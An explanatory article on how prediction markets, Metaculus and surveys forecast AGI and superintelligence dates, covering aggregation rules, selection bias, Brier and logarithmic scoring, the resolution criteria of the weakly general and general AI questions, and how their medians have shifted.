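# Prediction markets and polls on AI timelines: thin participation, loose definitions and calibration

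## How forecasts of AI milestones are collected and scored

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated milestone. Forecasting websites, betting exchanges and survey teams publish these forecasts as either a year or the probability that the milestone comes before a given date. Journalists and policy analysts quote them as what the crowd or the experts expect. Each figure depends on who answered, the exact wording of the question and the rule for combining answers into one number. Changing any of these can move the date by years, even when nobody's view of the technology has changed.

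Most of these forecasts concern one of two milestones. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though forecasters define it in many different ways. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. They conclude that differing definitions cause much of the apparent disagreement about dates, but that a good deal remains among people who use the same definition and data. Language models drafted most of the text, which human researchers directed and checked and the research organisation RAND published. The second milestone is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as any intellect that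 "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition includes no measure for "greatly" or "virtually all", so two careful observers could disagree about whether the same machine qualifies.

Anyone who wants to score a forecast has to settle such disputes beforehand by writing resolution criteria, the rules that decide how and when a question closes with an answer. The *FAQ* of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question. Metaculus prefers a question about the country's score in a named annual report on political freedom, because readers can agree both before and after the event on what counts as the answer. It may annul a question if events turn out in a way that the criteria do not cover.

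Checkable criteria usually cover less than the idea behind them. Suppose two forecasters agree on every development in AI over the next twenty years, but one takes AGI to mean passing university examinations and the other takes it to mean running a factory. Their dates for AGI may be fifteen years apart, and the average of the two describes neither event. For a few questions it considers especially important, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, a person or group whose judgement decides the outcome. This guards against a question ending without an answer, but forecasters must then predict how the judges will rule as well as how the technology will develop.

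### Four ways of collecting forecasts

Metaculus pools people's forecasts without having them bet money. Anyone can register for free and enter a probability or, on a question about a date, a curve of probabilities over possible dates. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists the rewards as yearly accuracy leaderboards, medals, cash prizes in some tournaments and the satisfaction of being right. The blog Astral Codex Ten announced one tournament with cash prizes in *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*. It invited both newcomers and experienced forecasters and divided $10,000 according to the forecasts that stood on 17 January. Metaculus publishes the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

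Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay one unit if an event happens and nothing if it does not, and observers read the price as a probability. A trader who believes the chance is 40% when the price is 0.30 expects to gain 0.10 on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. On Manifold, users write many of the questions themselves and trade with play money called mana. An automated market maker, a formula that stands ready to trade with anyone, sets the price. According to *AI Timeline Prediction Markets*, a page that the research project AI Impacts last updated in January 2024, users could at that time buy mana with real currency or earn it on the site, and could donate it to charity but not withdraw it.

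Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where the same kind of contract trades for real money. Who can take part depends on the exchange's checks, the law where the customer lives and having money to stake. Here too the published number is a price rather than an average of opinions, so a trader who stakes $10,000 can move it as far as a thousand people who stake $10 each. That can make the price more accurate if the large trader knows more. But in a thin market, where there are so few traders or so little money that a single modest trade visibly moves the price, the price may reflect one person's view at one moment rather than a crowd's.

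Real-money markets also cannot reward a correct forecast of an event that prevents the payout, as AI Impacts points out. Someone who expects human-level AI to cause human extinction has no financial reason to buy a contract that pays out if it arrives, however confident she is. This argument applies less to a trader who expects to sell at a higher price before the event, and not at all to those who expect a benign outcome. It is therefore a reason to doubt the market price, but it doesn't show how much to correct it.

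For surveys and recruited panels, the organisers choose whom to invite, such as researchers who have published at certain conferences or people with a strong record in earlier tournaments, and those invited decide whether to answer. Survey respondents seldom stand to gain from accuracy, since many of the milestones may be decades away, but panels sometimes pay fees or prizes. Organisers usually publish the median answer. Unlike an open website, a survey can have a list of everyone who might have answered, so its organisers can calculate a response rate.

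The rule for combining answers matters more for AI dates than for most subjects, because the answers vary so widely. If five people say 2028, 2030, 2032, 2045 and 2100, the median is 2032 and the mean is 2047. A single answer of "never" makes the mean impossible to compute, though the median can still be found. Platforms use different rules. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) lists a weighted median for Metaculus, a mean of the most recent 40% of each person's forecasts for Good Judgment Open, and an initially unweighted mean for INFER that later gives more weight to the forecasters with the best record. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, the choice may make little difference. For example, one Metaculus page with 83 forecasters displayed a median of 50.0% and a mean of 47.8%.

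### How Metaculus computes its community prediction

According to its handbook, Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these forecasts from oldest (1) to newest (N). It then takes their weighted median, giving forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* states the same formula but applies it to one person's successive forecasts, which conflicts with the handbook, where the numbering runs across people.

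This formula gives recent forecasts much more weight. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast carries about 5% of the total weight, compared with 1% under equal weighting, and the newest twelve carry about half. With 1,600 forecasters, roughly the newest 54 carry half. Metaculus wants the number to respond to news while outliers still have little effect. Its handbook gives a rule of thumb that the figure shifts substantially once about the square root of the total number of forecasters have updated, or about 40 out of 1,600. If a group rushes to a question after a striking product launch, that group therefore largely sets the number for a while.

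People can also withdraw their forecasts, which can move the community prediction even when nobody has changed their mind. In the handbook's example, which leaves out the recency weights, Alex says 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it drops to 50%. By default, the platform withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update, though users can choose another setting. Under the default, an untouched forecast lasts about three days on a question open for a month, but five years on one open for fifty years, as questions about AI milestones may be.

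The handbook has no rule on whether the "Total Forecasters" count on a question page includes people who have since withdrawn, so it is safest to read the count as an upper limit on the number of people whose views are in the current community prediction. That prediction excludes bots unless the page indicates otherwise.

For a date question, each forecaster spreads 100% of probability over the possible dates, including dates beyond the end of the scale if the question allows it, and the platform merges these curves into one. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), which used Metaculus forecasts, describes the merged curve as a weighted combination of the individual ones, though it used equal weights for its own analysis. Newspapers quote the median of the merged curve, the date with half of the probability on each side. The page also lists the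 25th and 75th percentiles, or quartiles. Half of the probability lies between them, so even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the true date should fall outside that range half of the time.

The quartiles of a merged forecast reflect both each forecaster's uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters. For example, if one forecaster is almost sure of 2030 and another is almost sure of 2050, and both have equal weight, the merged forecast has quartiles near 2030 and 2050. Its median can fall in the 2040s, when neither forecaster expects the milestone to happen.

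Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens, so that the earliest answers do not anchor the later ones, and then reveals it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* acknowledges that a user could earn decent scores from then on by copying it. On a question that has been open for years, many of the later forecasts come from people who could see the median, so the number of forecasts overstates the number of independent opinions.

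### Sampling error and selection bias

A group's average answer can differ from the average opinion of the population a reader has in mind because of sampling error or selection bias. Sampling error is the difference that arises by chance from which people are picked. If the organisers pick people at random, its typical size is the standard deviation of opinion divided by the square root of the number picked, so four times as many respondents halve it. Selection bias arises when people's willingness to answer is correlated with their answers, and adding more respondents of the same kind does not remove it.

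The Metaculus handbook explains that crowds do well because individual biases tend to cancel, provided that the whole group does not lean the same way. Sometimes the group does lean the same way. In the mpox study, 442 forecasters made 1,275 predictions, and most of those who forecast a number placed their median below the true value, so averaging their forecasts kept the error.

It is hard to establish who takes part in an open platform. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025) puts the Metaculus community at about 15,000 and reports that the platform collects no demographic data. In the tournament it analysed, 47 participants made 471 predictions, an average of about ten each, but the median participant made only three, so a few enthusiasts supplied most of the predictions. Metaculus lists among its main subjects AI and effective altruism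 (a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and in which the risks of advanced AI are a leading concern). The views of an audience with those interests probably differ from those of a random selection of engineers or economists on AGI, but without data on the participants nobody can say by how much.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity in 2018 that shows how much such a lean can matter. Take a population in which a share f answers. Let R be 1 for those who answer and 0 for the rest, and let Y be each person's opinion, say the year in which they expect AGI. Then

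error of the mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between R and Y across the whole population and σ is the standard deviation of Y. The proof is short. The mean among those who answer differs from the population mean by the covariance of R and Y divided by f. That covariance equals ρ times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula. It holds exactly for any group of respondents, however they came to answer.

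Suppose a field has 20,000 researchers, 400 of them volunteer an answer, and the correlation between answering and opinion is 0.05 in size, which most social scientists would dismiss as negligible. Then f is 0.02, √((1 − f)/f) is √49 = 7, and the mean is off by 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 standard deviations. If opinions have a standard deviation of ten years, the error is three and a half years. A random sample of 400 would typically miss by about half a year.

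One can restate the damage as an effective sample size, the number of random draws that would typically give an error as large:

effective size = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

With the numbers above, this is 0.0204 × 400, or about 8, so the 400 volunteers' answers are about as informative as those of eight people chosen at random. The usual margin of error, computed from the 400 answers, would be plus or minus one year, even though the mean is three and a half years off.

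A small difference in response rates is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. If half of the 20,000 expect AGI soon and half do not, and 270 people in the first group and 130 in the second respond, the response rates are 2.7% and 1.3% and the correlation is exactly 0.05. The respondents then favour "soon" by about two to one, although the field is evenly split. A higher response rate is the best protection because it shrinks the square root quickly. If half of the population responds, the square root falls from 7 to 1, and the same correlation produces an error of 0.05 standard deviations.

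The identity has limits as a tool for judging AI forecasts. Nobody can observe ρ directly, because that would require the opinions of the people who did not answer. The identity applies to means, and medians have no equally simple formula, though they suffer from the same bias. It also requires a defined population. A survey of AI researchers has one, so the identity bears directly on the claim that "researchers expect" some date. Metaculus does not present its questions as polls, and its users may forecast better than the public even if they don't represent it. Selection bias undermines the inference from "these people said 2033" to "experts in general think 2033", but an unrepresentative group can still be right, so judging whether 2033 is a good forecast requires a record of the group's accuracy.

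### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance occur. The Brier score measures how close forecasts came to the outcomes. It is the average, across questions, of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

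| Question | Outcome | Ann says | Squared gap | Ben says | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | happened | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | happened | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 3 | happened | 60% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 4 | did not | 60% | 0.36 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 5 | did not | 60% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Brier score | | | 0.24 | | 0.054 |

Ann said 60% five times and three of the events happened, so her calibration on these questions is perfect. Yet her score is barely better than that of someone who knows nothing. Ben's score is far better because he distinguished the events that would happen from those that would not. Five questions are too few to show whether Ben is calibrated, because he used each probability only once. Testing calibration requires many forecasts at or near each probability.

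Ann's 0.24 equals 0.6 × 0.4, and that is no accident. If an event truly has probability p and the forecaster says p, then with probability p the squared gap is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − p it is p². The expected score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

A perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 on questions where she says 50%, 0.09 where she says 90% and about 0.02 where she says 98%. Brier scores from different sets of questions therefore can't be compared without knowing how hard the questions were. A platform that repeatedly asks whether an unlikely event will happen within the next week will get excellent scores with little skill. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community prediction on questions that resolved in 2021, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were nearly certain beforehand.

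If a forecaster says p and the true probability is q, her expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term is smallest when p equals q, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating her real belief. Being ten percentage points too high on every question adds only 0.01 to her expected score, a difference that chance can easily hide in a set of a few dozen questions.

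Metaculus scores its forecasters by another proper rule, the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Its *Scores FAQ* uses a die to explain why a rule should be proper. If the score were simply the probability placed on the true outcome, a person asked whether a fair die will show a six would expect 0.80 for saying 5% and only 0.72 for the honest answer of 17%. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest answer has the best expected score, at −0.45 against −0.54 for saying 5%. The logarithmic rule also penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who said 99.9% and was wrong gets −6.9, compared with −4.6 for 99%, while the Brier scores for the two mistakes are 0.998 and 0.980. Metaculus turns these logarithms into a Baseline score, which compares a forecast with chance, and a Peer score, which compares it with the other forecasts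 on the question.

Both scores are averages over the whole planned life of a question, and if the event comes early, the remaining time counts as zero. This rule stops forecasters from exploiting questions that can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the end. It also reduces the reward for long-range AI questions. If a question is due to run for fifty years but resolves after ten, someone who has held a forecast worth 50 points throughout gets 10 points, a decade after making it. Until a question resolves, a forecast of AGI in 2035 and one of AGI in 2060 both earn nothing. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and any evidence on calibration has to come from nearer and narrower AI questions that have already closed.

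## Metaculus on the first "weakly general" and the first "general" AI

Many of the dates that newspapers quote for AGI come from two Metaculus questions. Anthony, a Metaculus user, opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) on 18 January. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed on 23 August. Each question defines its kind of AI as a single system that passes four fixed tests. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and 8 November 2030 for general AI, from about 1,900.

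### Four tests for weakly general AI

Metaculus originally titled the first question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the full rules are still available under that title. A typical college-educated person should find all four tests easy.

The first is a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The system must reliably pass one "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from May 2023, reconstructs how its finals worked up to 2018. Four judges, four chatbots and four people met over four rounds. In each round a judge questioned one chatbot and one person for 25 minutes, so every chatbot faced 100 minutes of questioning. Silver required a chatbot to fool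 half of the judges. Mitsuku, the 2018 winner, took the bronze medal and fell far short of the silver threshold.

Even a perfect imitator would sometimes lose by chance, according to the post. If the judges cannot tell machine from person, each picks wrongly half of the time, and there is an 11/16 (69%) chance that at least two of the four do so. A perfect imitator would miss the silver medal in almost a third of finals, while a much weaker chatbot that fools each judge 30% of the time would win silver in 35% of them. One contest can hardly distinguish the two, so "reliably" has to mean several contests, and the criteria don't specify how many.

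People disagree about whether current systems pass the Turing test. *Has AI Succeeded* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes those who think that language models have passed and show signs of intelligence, those who think they passed without being intelligent, and those who deny that they passed. The best-known passes come from chats of about five minutes with ordinary participants as judges. Metaculus administrators require a harder test for this question, an adversarial one with reasonably well informed judges. Such questioning would quickly expose a commercial chatbot, because it lectures users when refusing some requests and answers questions that most people couldn't. Mitsuku's creator, Steve Worswick, observed that a person asked for the population of Norway would probably answer "no idea". Somebody would have to retrain a model to impersonate a person, and developers have little commercial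 reason to do that.

The second test is a score of 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the WinoGrande dataset. A Winograd schema is a sentence containing a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" must be the trophy. Each item offers two options, so guessing scores 50%. Language models tuned for WinoGrande had passed 90% by 2022, and anyone with access to a newer model can run the test cheaply.

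For the third, the system must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, working only from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600 out of 800. OpenAI reported 700 for its model GPT-4 in 2023, and later systems solve far harder mathematics. The obstacle is a requirement that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Old exams are widely available online, and developers train on much of the web but seldom publish what they used, so outsiders can't check whether a model meets the requirement. Read literally, the requirement could exclude every leading model, however good it is at mathematics.

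The fourth test is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 platform game that learning programs long failed at because its rewards are rare. The system must learn to explore all 24 rooms, using only the screen and the standard controls, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play, or 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. An OpenAI agent built for such games found all 24 rooms in 2018, but it needed billions of frames. Anyone with an emulator could give a 2026 model the same task. Forum users have guessed that systems could already pass, though one of them added that nobody seemed to be trying. The word "learn" is also ambiguous here, since a language model was probably trained on walkthroughs of the game.

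One "unified" system has to do all of this. It must be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or name the objects on the screen while it plays, so a developer can't qualify by combining four specialised programs. Forum users have argued over how much this requirement achieves. Its defenders expect any single system with four such different skills to be good at many other things. A critic replied that a developer could satisfy the wording by training an existing model further on exactly these four tasks, and that the model might be no better at anything else.

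### What happens without a Loebner Prize

The organisers last held the contest in 2019, in a format without judges, and then discontinued it. Two years later a Metaculus user opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), which attracted five forecasters. Their combined forecast had a median of July 2031 and quartiles of May 2026 and June 2037. It gave a 10.4% probability to an award before 20 October 2021, less than four weeks after the question opened. Metaculus resolved the question "Ambiguous" on 27 October 2021, presumably because nobody remained to award the medal.

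The weakly general question is better protected because it requires only a test of the same type. It can resolve through a direct demonstration or through a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The question can therefore resolve without anyone holding a Turing test, but the outcome then depends on the developers' statement or the votes of three people. A yearly contest would have produced a public result whether or not any developer wanted one. Now somebody has to find judges, pay them and persuade others that the format was fair.

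A forecast that depends on such a test can be left unresolved. The related Metaculus question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026* drew 791 forecasters and had a community prediction of 60%. In December 2024, it was closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution.

A trader on Manifold asked the creator of the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* what would happen if nobody attempted the Loebner-type test. The creator answered that he would resolve the market to "yes" if he believed that a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. That rule lets the market resolve on time, but traders are then betting on his opinion and on his judgment of what the experts think.

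### Four tests for general AI

The second question starts with a harder Turing test, which lasts two hours and lets participants send images and audio as well as text. The organisers instruct the judges to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to unmask the machine. A single pass is enough if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed. No standing contest offers this format, so a research group would have to recruit the judges and run the test. In October 2025, the median forecast among the 175 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022) was 10 May 2029.

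In the next test, the system is given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, and must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, without help. One demonstration is again enough. High scores on written tests are no evidence that a system can do this, and a robotics laboratory would have to choose to attempt it. This test is probably the main reason the general question has a later median than the weakly general one, which requires no physical work.

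The third test, which anyone can run, uses a question-and-answer dataset compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, covering 57 subjects, including law and virology. The system needs a mean accuracy of at least 90%. OpenAI reported 92.3% for its model o1 in 2024, so the leading systems of 2026 very probably pass.

Metaculus has relaxed this criterion. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the Metaculus question, preserves an older wording that also required at least 75% in every subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which stored a copy of the Metaculus page, shows that this requirement was gone by 15 March 2026. A system that scores 95% in fifty subjects and 60% in the other seven averages 90.7%, so it would have failed under the older wording but would pass now. The general question's medians from before and after the change are therefore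 forecasts of slightly different events.

The last test is programming, where the system must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, another benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues. A problem counts as solved only if the system's first answer passes every test case. Developers now mostly publish scores on newer and harder coding benchmarks, so somebody would have to run APPS for this purpose. Their 2026 models would probably do well, but faulty test cases could keep a good programmer below 90%.

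The "general" AI question resolves at the first of three events: a demonstration of all four tests, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote by the author and two experts. A forum user pointed out that, because of the robot test, a system that could do all the world's office work and transform the economy would not count if it could not assemble the model car.

### How the medians have moved

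The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news article from about spring 2023, recorded the early history of both questions. The table combines that history with figures from later copies of the Metaculus pages. Quartiles are in brackets, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Date | Weakly general AI | Forecasters | General AI | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
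| Early 2020 | 2050 | about 20 | – | – | The Decoder |
| About spring 2022 | Oct 2042 | – | mid-2057 | – | The Decoder |
| About spring 2023 | Jan 2026 | 747 | Oct 2031 | – | The Decoder |
| Before Feb 2025 | – | – | 29 Nov 2031 (Jun 2027–Apr 2042) | 1,421 | Metaculus |
| Feb 2025 | – | – | 4 Apr 2030 (Oct 2026–Apr 2038) | 1,499 | Metaculus |
| Before Jul 2025 | 21 Oct 2027 (Dec 2025–Mar 2032) | 1,523 | 31 Jul 2032 | – | Metaculus |
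| 18 Jul 2025 | 2 May 2027 (Dec 2025–May 2030) | 1,663 | – | – | Metaculus |
| 9 Aug 2025 | – | – | Jul 2032 (Nov 2027–Dec 2041) | 1,741 | Metaculus |
| 31 Aug 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 (Jan 2026–Jun 2030) | 1,674 | – | – | Metaculus |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | about 1,700 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028–Jun 2045) | about 1,800 | Metaculus |
| Mar 2026 | 11 Apr 2028 | about 1,700 | Sep 2032 | about 1,800 | Longterm Wiki, Longterm Wiki |
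| 20 Jun 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 (Nov 2026–Mar 2032) | about 1,700 | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029–Jun 2041) | about 1,900 | Metaculus |
| After 20 Jun 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (Sep 2026–Nov 2029) | about 1,800 | 8 Nov 2030 (Mar 2028–Oct 2036) | about 1,900 | Metaculus |

By far the largest change came in the year to spring 2023, when the median for weakly general AI moved almost 17 years earlier and the median for general AI about 25 years earlier. The Decoder attributed this to advances in language models. But between July and September 2022, the general AI median moved about seven years later, from 28 June 2036 to 30 July 2043, according to a forum user.

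Since 2023, the median forecast date for weakly general AI has mostly moved later as time passed. In spring 2023 it was January 2026, nearly three years away, but the question was still open after that date. The median was a little under two years away in July 2025 and two years away in June 2026.

Some of the later movement may reflect changes in who was forecasting more than forecasters changing their minds. Between February and August 2025, the median date for the first "general" AI moved later by more than two years, while the number of forecasters rose by 242. Because the community prediction weights recent forecasts so heavily, a few dozen newcomers with later dates could have produced the whole shift.

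The date of the last row is uncertain. It is recorded as both 26 July and 26 October 2026, and a separate reading dated 26 July gives medians of August 2028 and October 2032 instead. Users had posted 617 comments on the weakly general question by 20 June and 682 by the time of the last row. In the eight months before June they had posted only 52. The 65 new comments would mean about eight times the earlier pace if the row dates from July, and a little over twice that pace if it dates from October. October is therefore more plausible, though a striking product launch can set off a burst of comments. The counts show that at some point after 20 June the two medians were about ten months and more than two years earlier, respectively, than on that day, but not when the change happened or how long it lasted.

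### A quarter of the probability in the past

The date of that last row affects how to read its lower quartile, 23 September 2026. That date was still two months away in July but had passed by October, so in October it meant that forecasters collectively gave at least a 25% chance that the milestone had already happened, even though nobody had resolved the question.

Old forecasts alone do not explain the early lower quartile. The weakly general question runs from 2020 to 2200, so under the default withdrawal rule a forecast can stay in for 18 years without being updated. Someone who chose the summer of 2026 and never came back still counts. But the recency weights leave almost nothing of a forecast from 2023, so only those from the last few weeks or months can matter much. On 20 June, forecasters put less than a quarter of the probability on dates before 11 November 2026. For the lower quartile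 to reach 23 September, people must have entered new forecasts with more weight on very early dates.

Some forecasters may believe that an existing system already qualifies and that the judges will recognise this later. The rules allow for this, because the question resolves to the day the developers first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement comes afterwards. If a laboratory announced a model in June 2026 and the model passed all four tests in 2028, the question would resolve to June 2026. A forecaster who expects this should put probability on dates that have already passed.

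However, a forecaster would gain no points by putting probability on past dates. An older version of the page included a notice that predictions made after the resolution date neither earn nor lose points. If the milestone has already been reached, today's forecast does not count, and if it hasn't, any probability on past dates is wasted. A forecaster who cared only about her score would put none there, so any that appears must come from people who entered their honest belief anyway or had not updated their forecast recently.

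The dated copies also show that the lower quartile has usually been only a few months away. It was about five months ahead in July 2025, four at the end of August and almost five in June 2026. Forecasters kept giving about a one-in-four chance to the next few months, then moved the date later when nothing happened. This alone doesn't show bad forecasting, because an event with a one-in-four chance usually doesn't happen, and a single open question is weak evidence about calibration.

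### Fine print or label

All of this assumes that forecasters are predicting when an AI will pass the eight tests. They may instead be predicting when "AGI" will arrive, whatever they take the word to mean. Forum users have argued about this for years.

One critic, writing when the medians were 2027 and 2032, thought them unreasonably early if the criteria are read literally. A judge can identify a chatbot by asking for something that its developers forbid, and no leading model is likely to meet the SAT training clause. The critic concluded that many users were forecasting from a general feeling about AI. The labels encourage this, since the first question used to have "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title and the web address of the second still contains the phrase "date of artificial general intelligence". Metaculus also lets users propose and vote on "key factors" that might move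 a forecast. In March 2026, the top factors on the general question included a war over Taiwan, regulation, funding and delays in connecting data centres to the grid. None of the top factors that Longterm Wiki preserved mentions a Turing test, a model car or either benchmark.

Readers confuse the two. One forum writer summarised a Metaculus median as the date when AI would be better than humans "at all relevant tasks". When another user asked where the criteria required this, the writer replied that this was what AGI was supposed to mean.

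Others expected forecasters to take the wording seriously. They thought regular Metaculus users were used to checking how a question's rules differ from its intent, because the rules decide their scores. Early median dates can also make sense on a strict reading of the rules. The tests are all fairly short, so a system could pass every one and still be unable to handle a project that takes weeks. Someone who thinks machines are decades away from replacing most office workers can consistently expect both questions to resolve within a few years.

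The order of the medians gives this side some support. In October 2025 the medians were October 2027 for weakly general AI, May 2029 for the long adversarial Turing test and June 2033 for general AI, which requires a similar Turing test and three other feats. A careful reader would expect that order, but it is not strong evidence. The word "weakly" in the title would be enough to lead forecasters to put weakly general AI before general AI, and the Turing test question had about a tenth as many forecasters.

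The late end of the forecasts is harder to reconcile with a strict reading. If the SAT clause is binding and no one revives a Loebner-type contest, the question could stay open for decades. Yet in July 2025 Metaculus users gave a 75% chance to a date before May 2030 and only 1.5% to dates after 2200. Either many of them had not taken the clause into account or they expected the judges to waive it. Expecting a waiver is legitimate, but the forecast then depends on the leniency of three people as much as on the progress of AI. It may also be optimistic. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* wrote that it is not uncommon for Metaculus questions to resolve against the plain answer because of what most people consider a technicality.

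A more modest explanation is that most people spend little time on any one question. A forum user who defended Metaculus against charges of inconsistency counted only 601 users with more than 1,000 points, and one of them had reached that total by forecasting on just six questions. These volunteers choose among thousands of questions, each with a page of rules, and entering a careful probability curve takes effort. Probably some forecasters have studied the tests and many have skimmed them, and the published median combines their forecasts without showing how many are in each group. The median is therefore a poor guide to when AI will match people at most work. The weakly general date is more likely to be too early than too late for that milestone, because a system could pass the tests without being able to do most jobs. The general date could be too early, because its written tests are easier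 than most jobs, or too late, because its robot test is irrelevant to many of them. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the general question won't deserve the name AGI, but only seven people had traded.

Other AI questions also have unclear rules. One forum commentator guessed that 33% of AI questions on Metaculus and 66% of those on Manifold are significantly ambiguous, meaning that the ambiguity shifted his own probability by more than ten percentage points. He estimated that fewer than 5% of markets on Polymarket, which mostly cover other subjects, are contentious. His typical example of ambiguity was a benchmark question that does not specify whether a model may search the web, or try many times and submit its most common answer.

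These figures are a guess by one experienced user, who described no sample and no count. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, in which Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 96% of the questions their automated system writes are unambiguous, a higher rate than Metaculus achieves. This is consistent with some ambiguity on Metaculus, but it neither confirms nor refutes a rate of one third for AI questions, which are harder to word than most. The weakly general question would qualify as ambiguous by the commentator's standard. Two people could agree about every future AI system and still differ by far more than ten points on whether the question will resolve by 2030, if one applies the SAT clause strictly and the other expects the judges to ignore it.

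## Metaculus on the time from AGI to superintelligence

On two further Metaculus questions, forecasters estimate how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and a superintelligence. The Metaculus user Matthew Barnett posted *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* in May 2020. It concerns an "oracle", which in writing on superintelligence usually means a system that answers questions but takes no other action. Another user, casens, posted *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* in December 2021, about a superintelligence without that restriction. Possible answers range from one day to 30 years for the oracle and from one day to 50 years for superintelligent AI, and forecasters can put some of their probability beyond the upper limit. In the second half of 2026, the median for superintelligent AI was 28.1 months, from 357 forecasters.

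### What would count as superintelligent

Vasco Grilo, in *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told* (2025), offered to bet $10,000 that casens's question would not resolve before the end of 2028. In the argument that followed over the definition of superintelligent AI, he quoted the question's wording, which requires a system to perform "any task humans can perform in 2021" at least as well as the best humans in each domain. Fixing the year keeps the standard from rising as people learn to work with AI. But no finite series of tests can establish that a system can do any task, because it might still fail at one that wasn't tested.

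The definition includes a list of examples, and someone could test a few of them fairly easily.

| Example in the definition | Possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Top ranks of professional e-sports | Matches against leading teams | Organisers must admit a machine |
| Top ranks of physical sports | Matches between robots and professionals | Somebody must build the robots and agree on limits to their strength |
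| Preparing and serving food | Blind tastings | No accepted ranking of the best cooks |
| Emotional and psychotherapeutic support | A randomised trial against leading therapists | Results take months |
| Insights that could win 2021 Nobel prizes | A panel of specialists | Prize committees often wait decades to judge a discovery |
| Original art and entertainment | Blind comparisons | Judges differ in taste |
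| Professional-level software and AI design | A set of assigned projects | "Professional-level" is a lower standard than "the best humans" |

The Nobel example is also ambiguous. It could mean discoveries as important as those that won in 2021, or those same discoveries, which any later system could look up. Metaculus has a separate question, *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022). In June 2026, its 70 forecasters had a median of June 2039, with quartiles of November 2029 and 2081. The median is years later than the dates the superintelligence forecasts imply, but the two don't conflict, because a committee might honour a discovery from 2030 a decade later or decide that only people can win.

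To qualify as superintelligent, an AI can either do every task itself or design other systems that do, such as one robot that beats professional footballers and another that performs brain surgery. The definition leaves open whether anybody has to build these robots. It could be read as accepting plans that engineers find convincing, or as requiring the robot to actually play football.

Under the definition, a gradually improving system qualifies once it can do any given task or can learn to in less than seven days, with access to the internet and to computing power and other resources similar to those of other AIs of its time. This clause is the easiest to test, since judges could name an unfamiliar task and check the system a week later. The test works well for learning a new computer game. For physical tasks, a week is too short to manufacture much, so the result again depends on whether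 a design counts.

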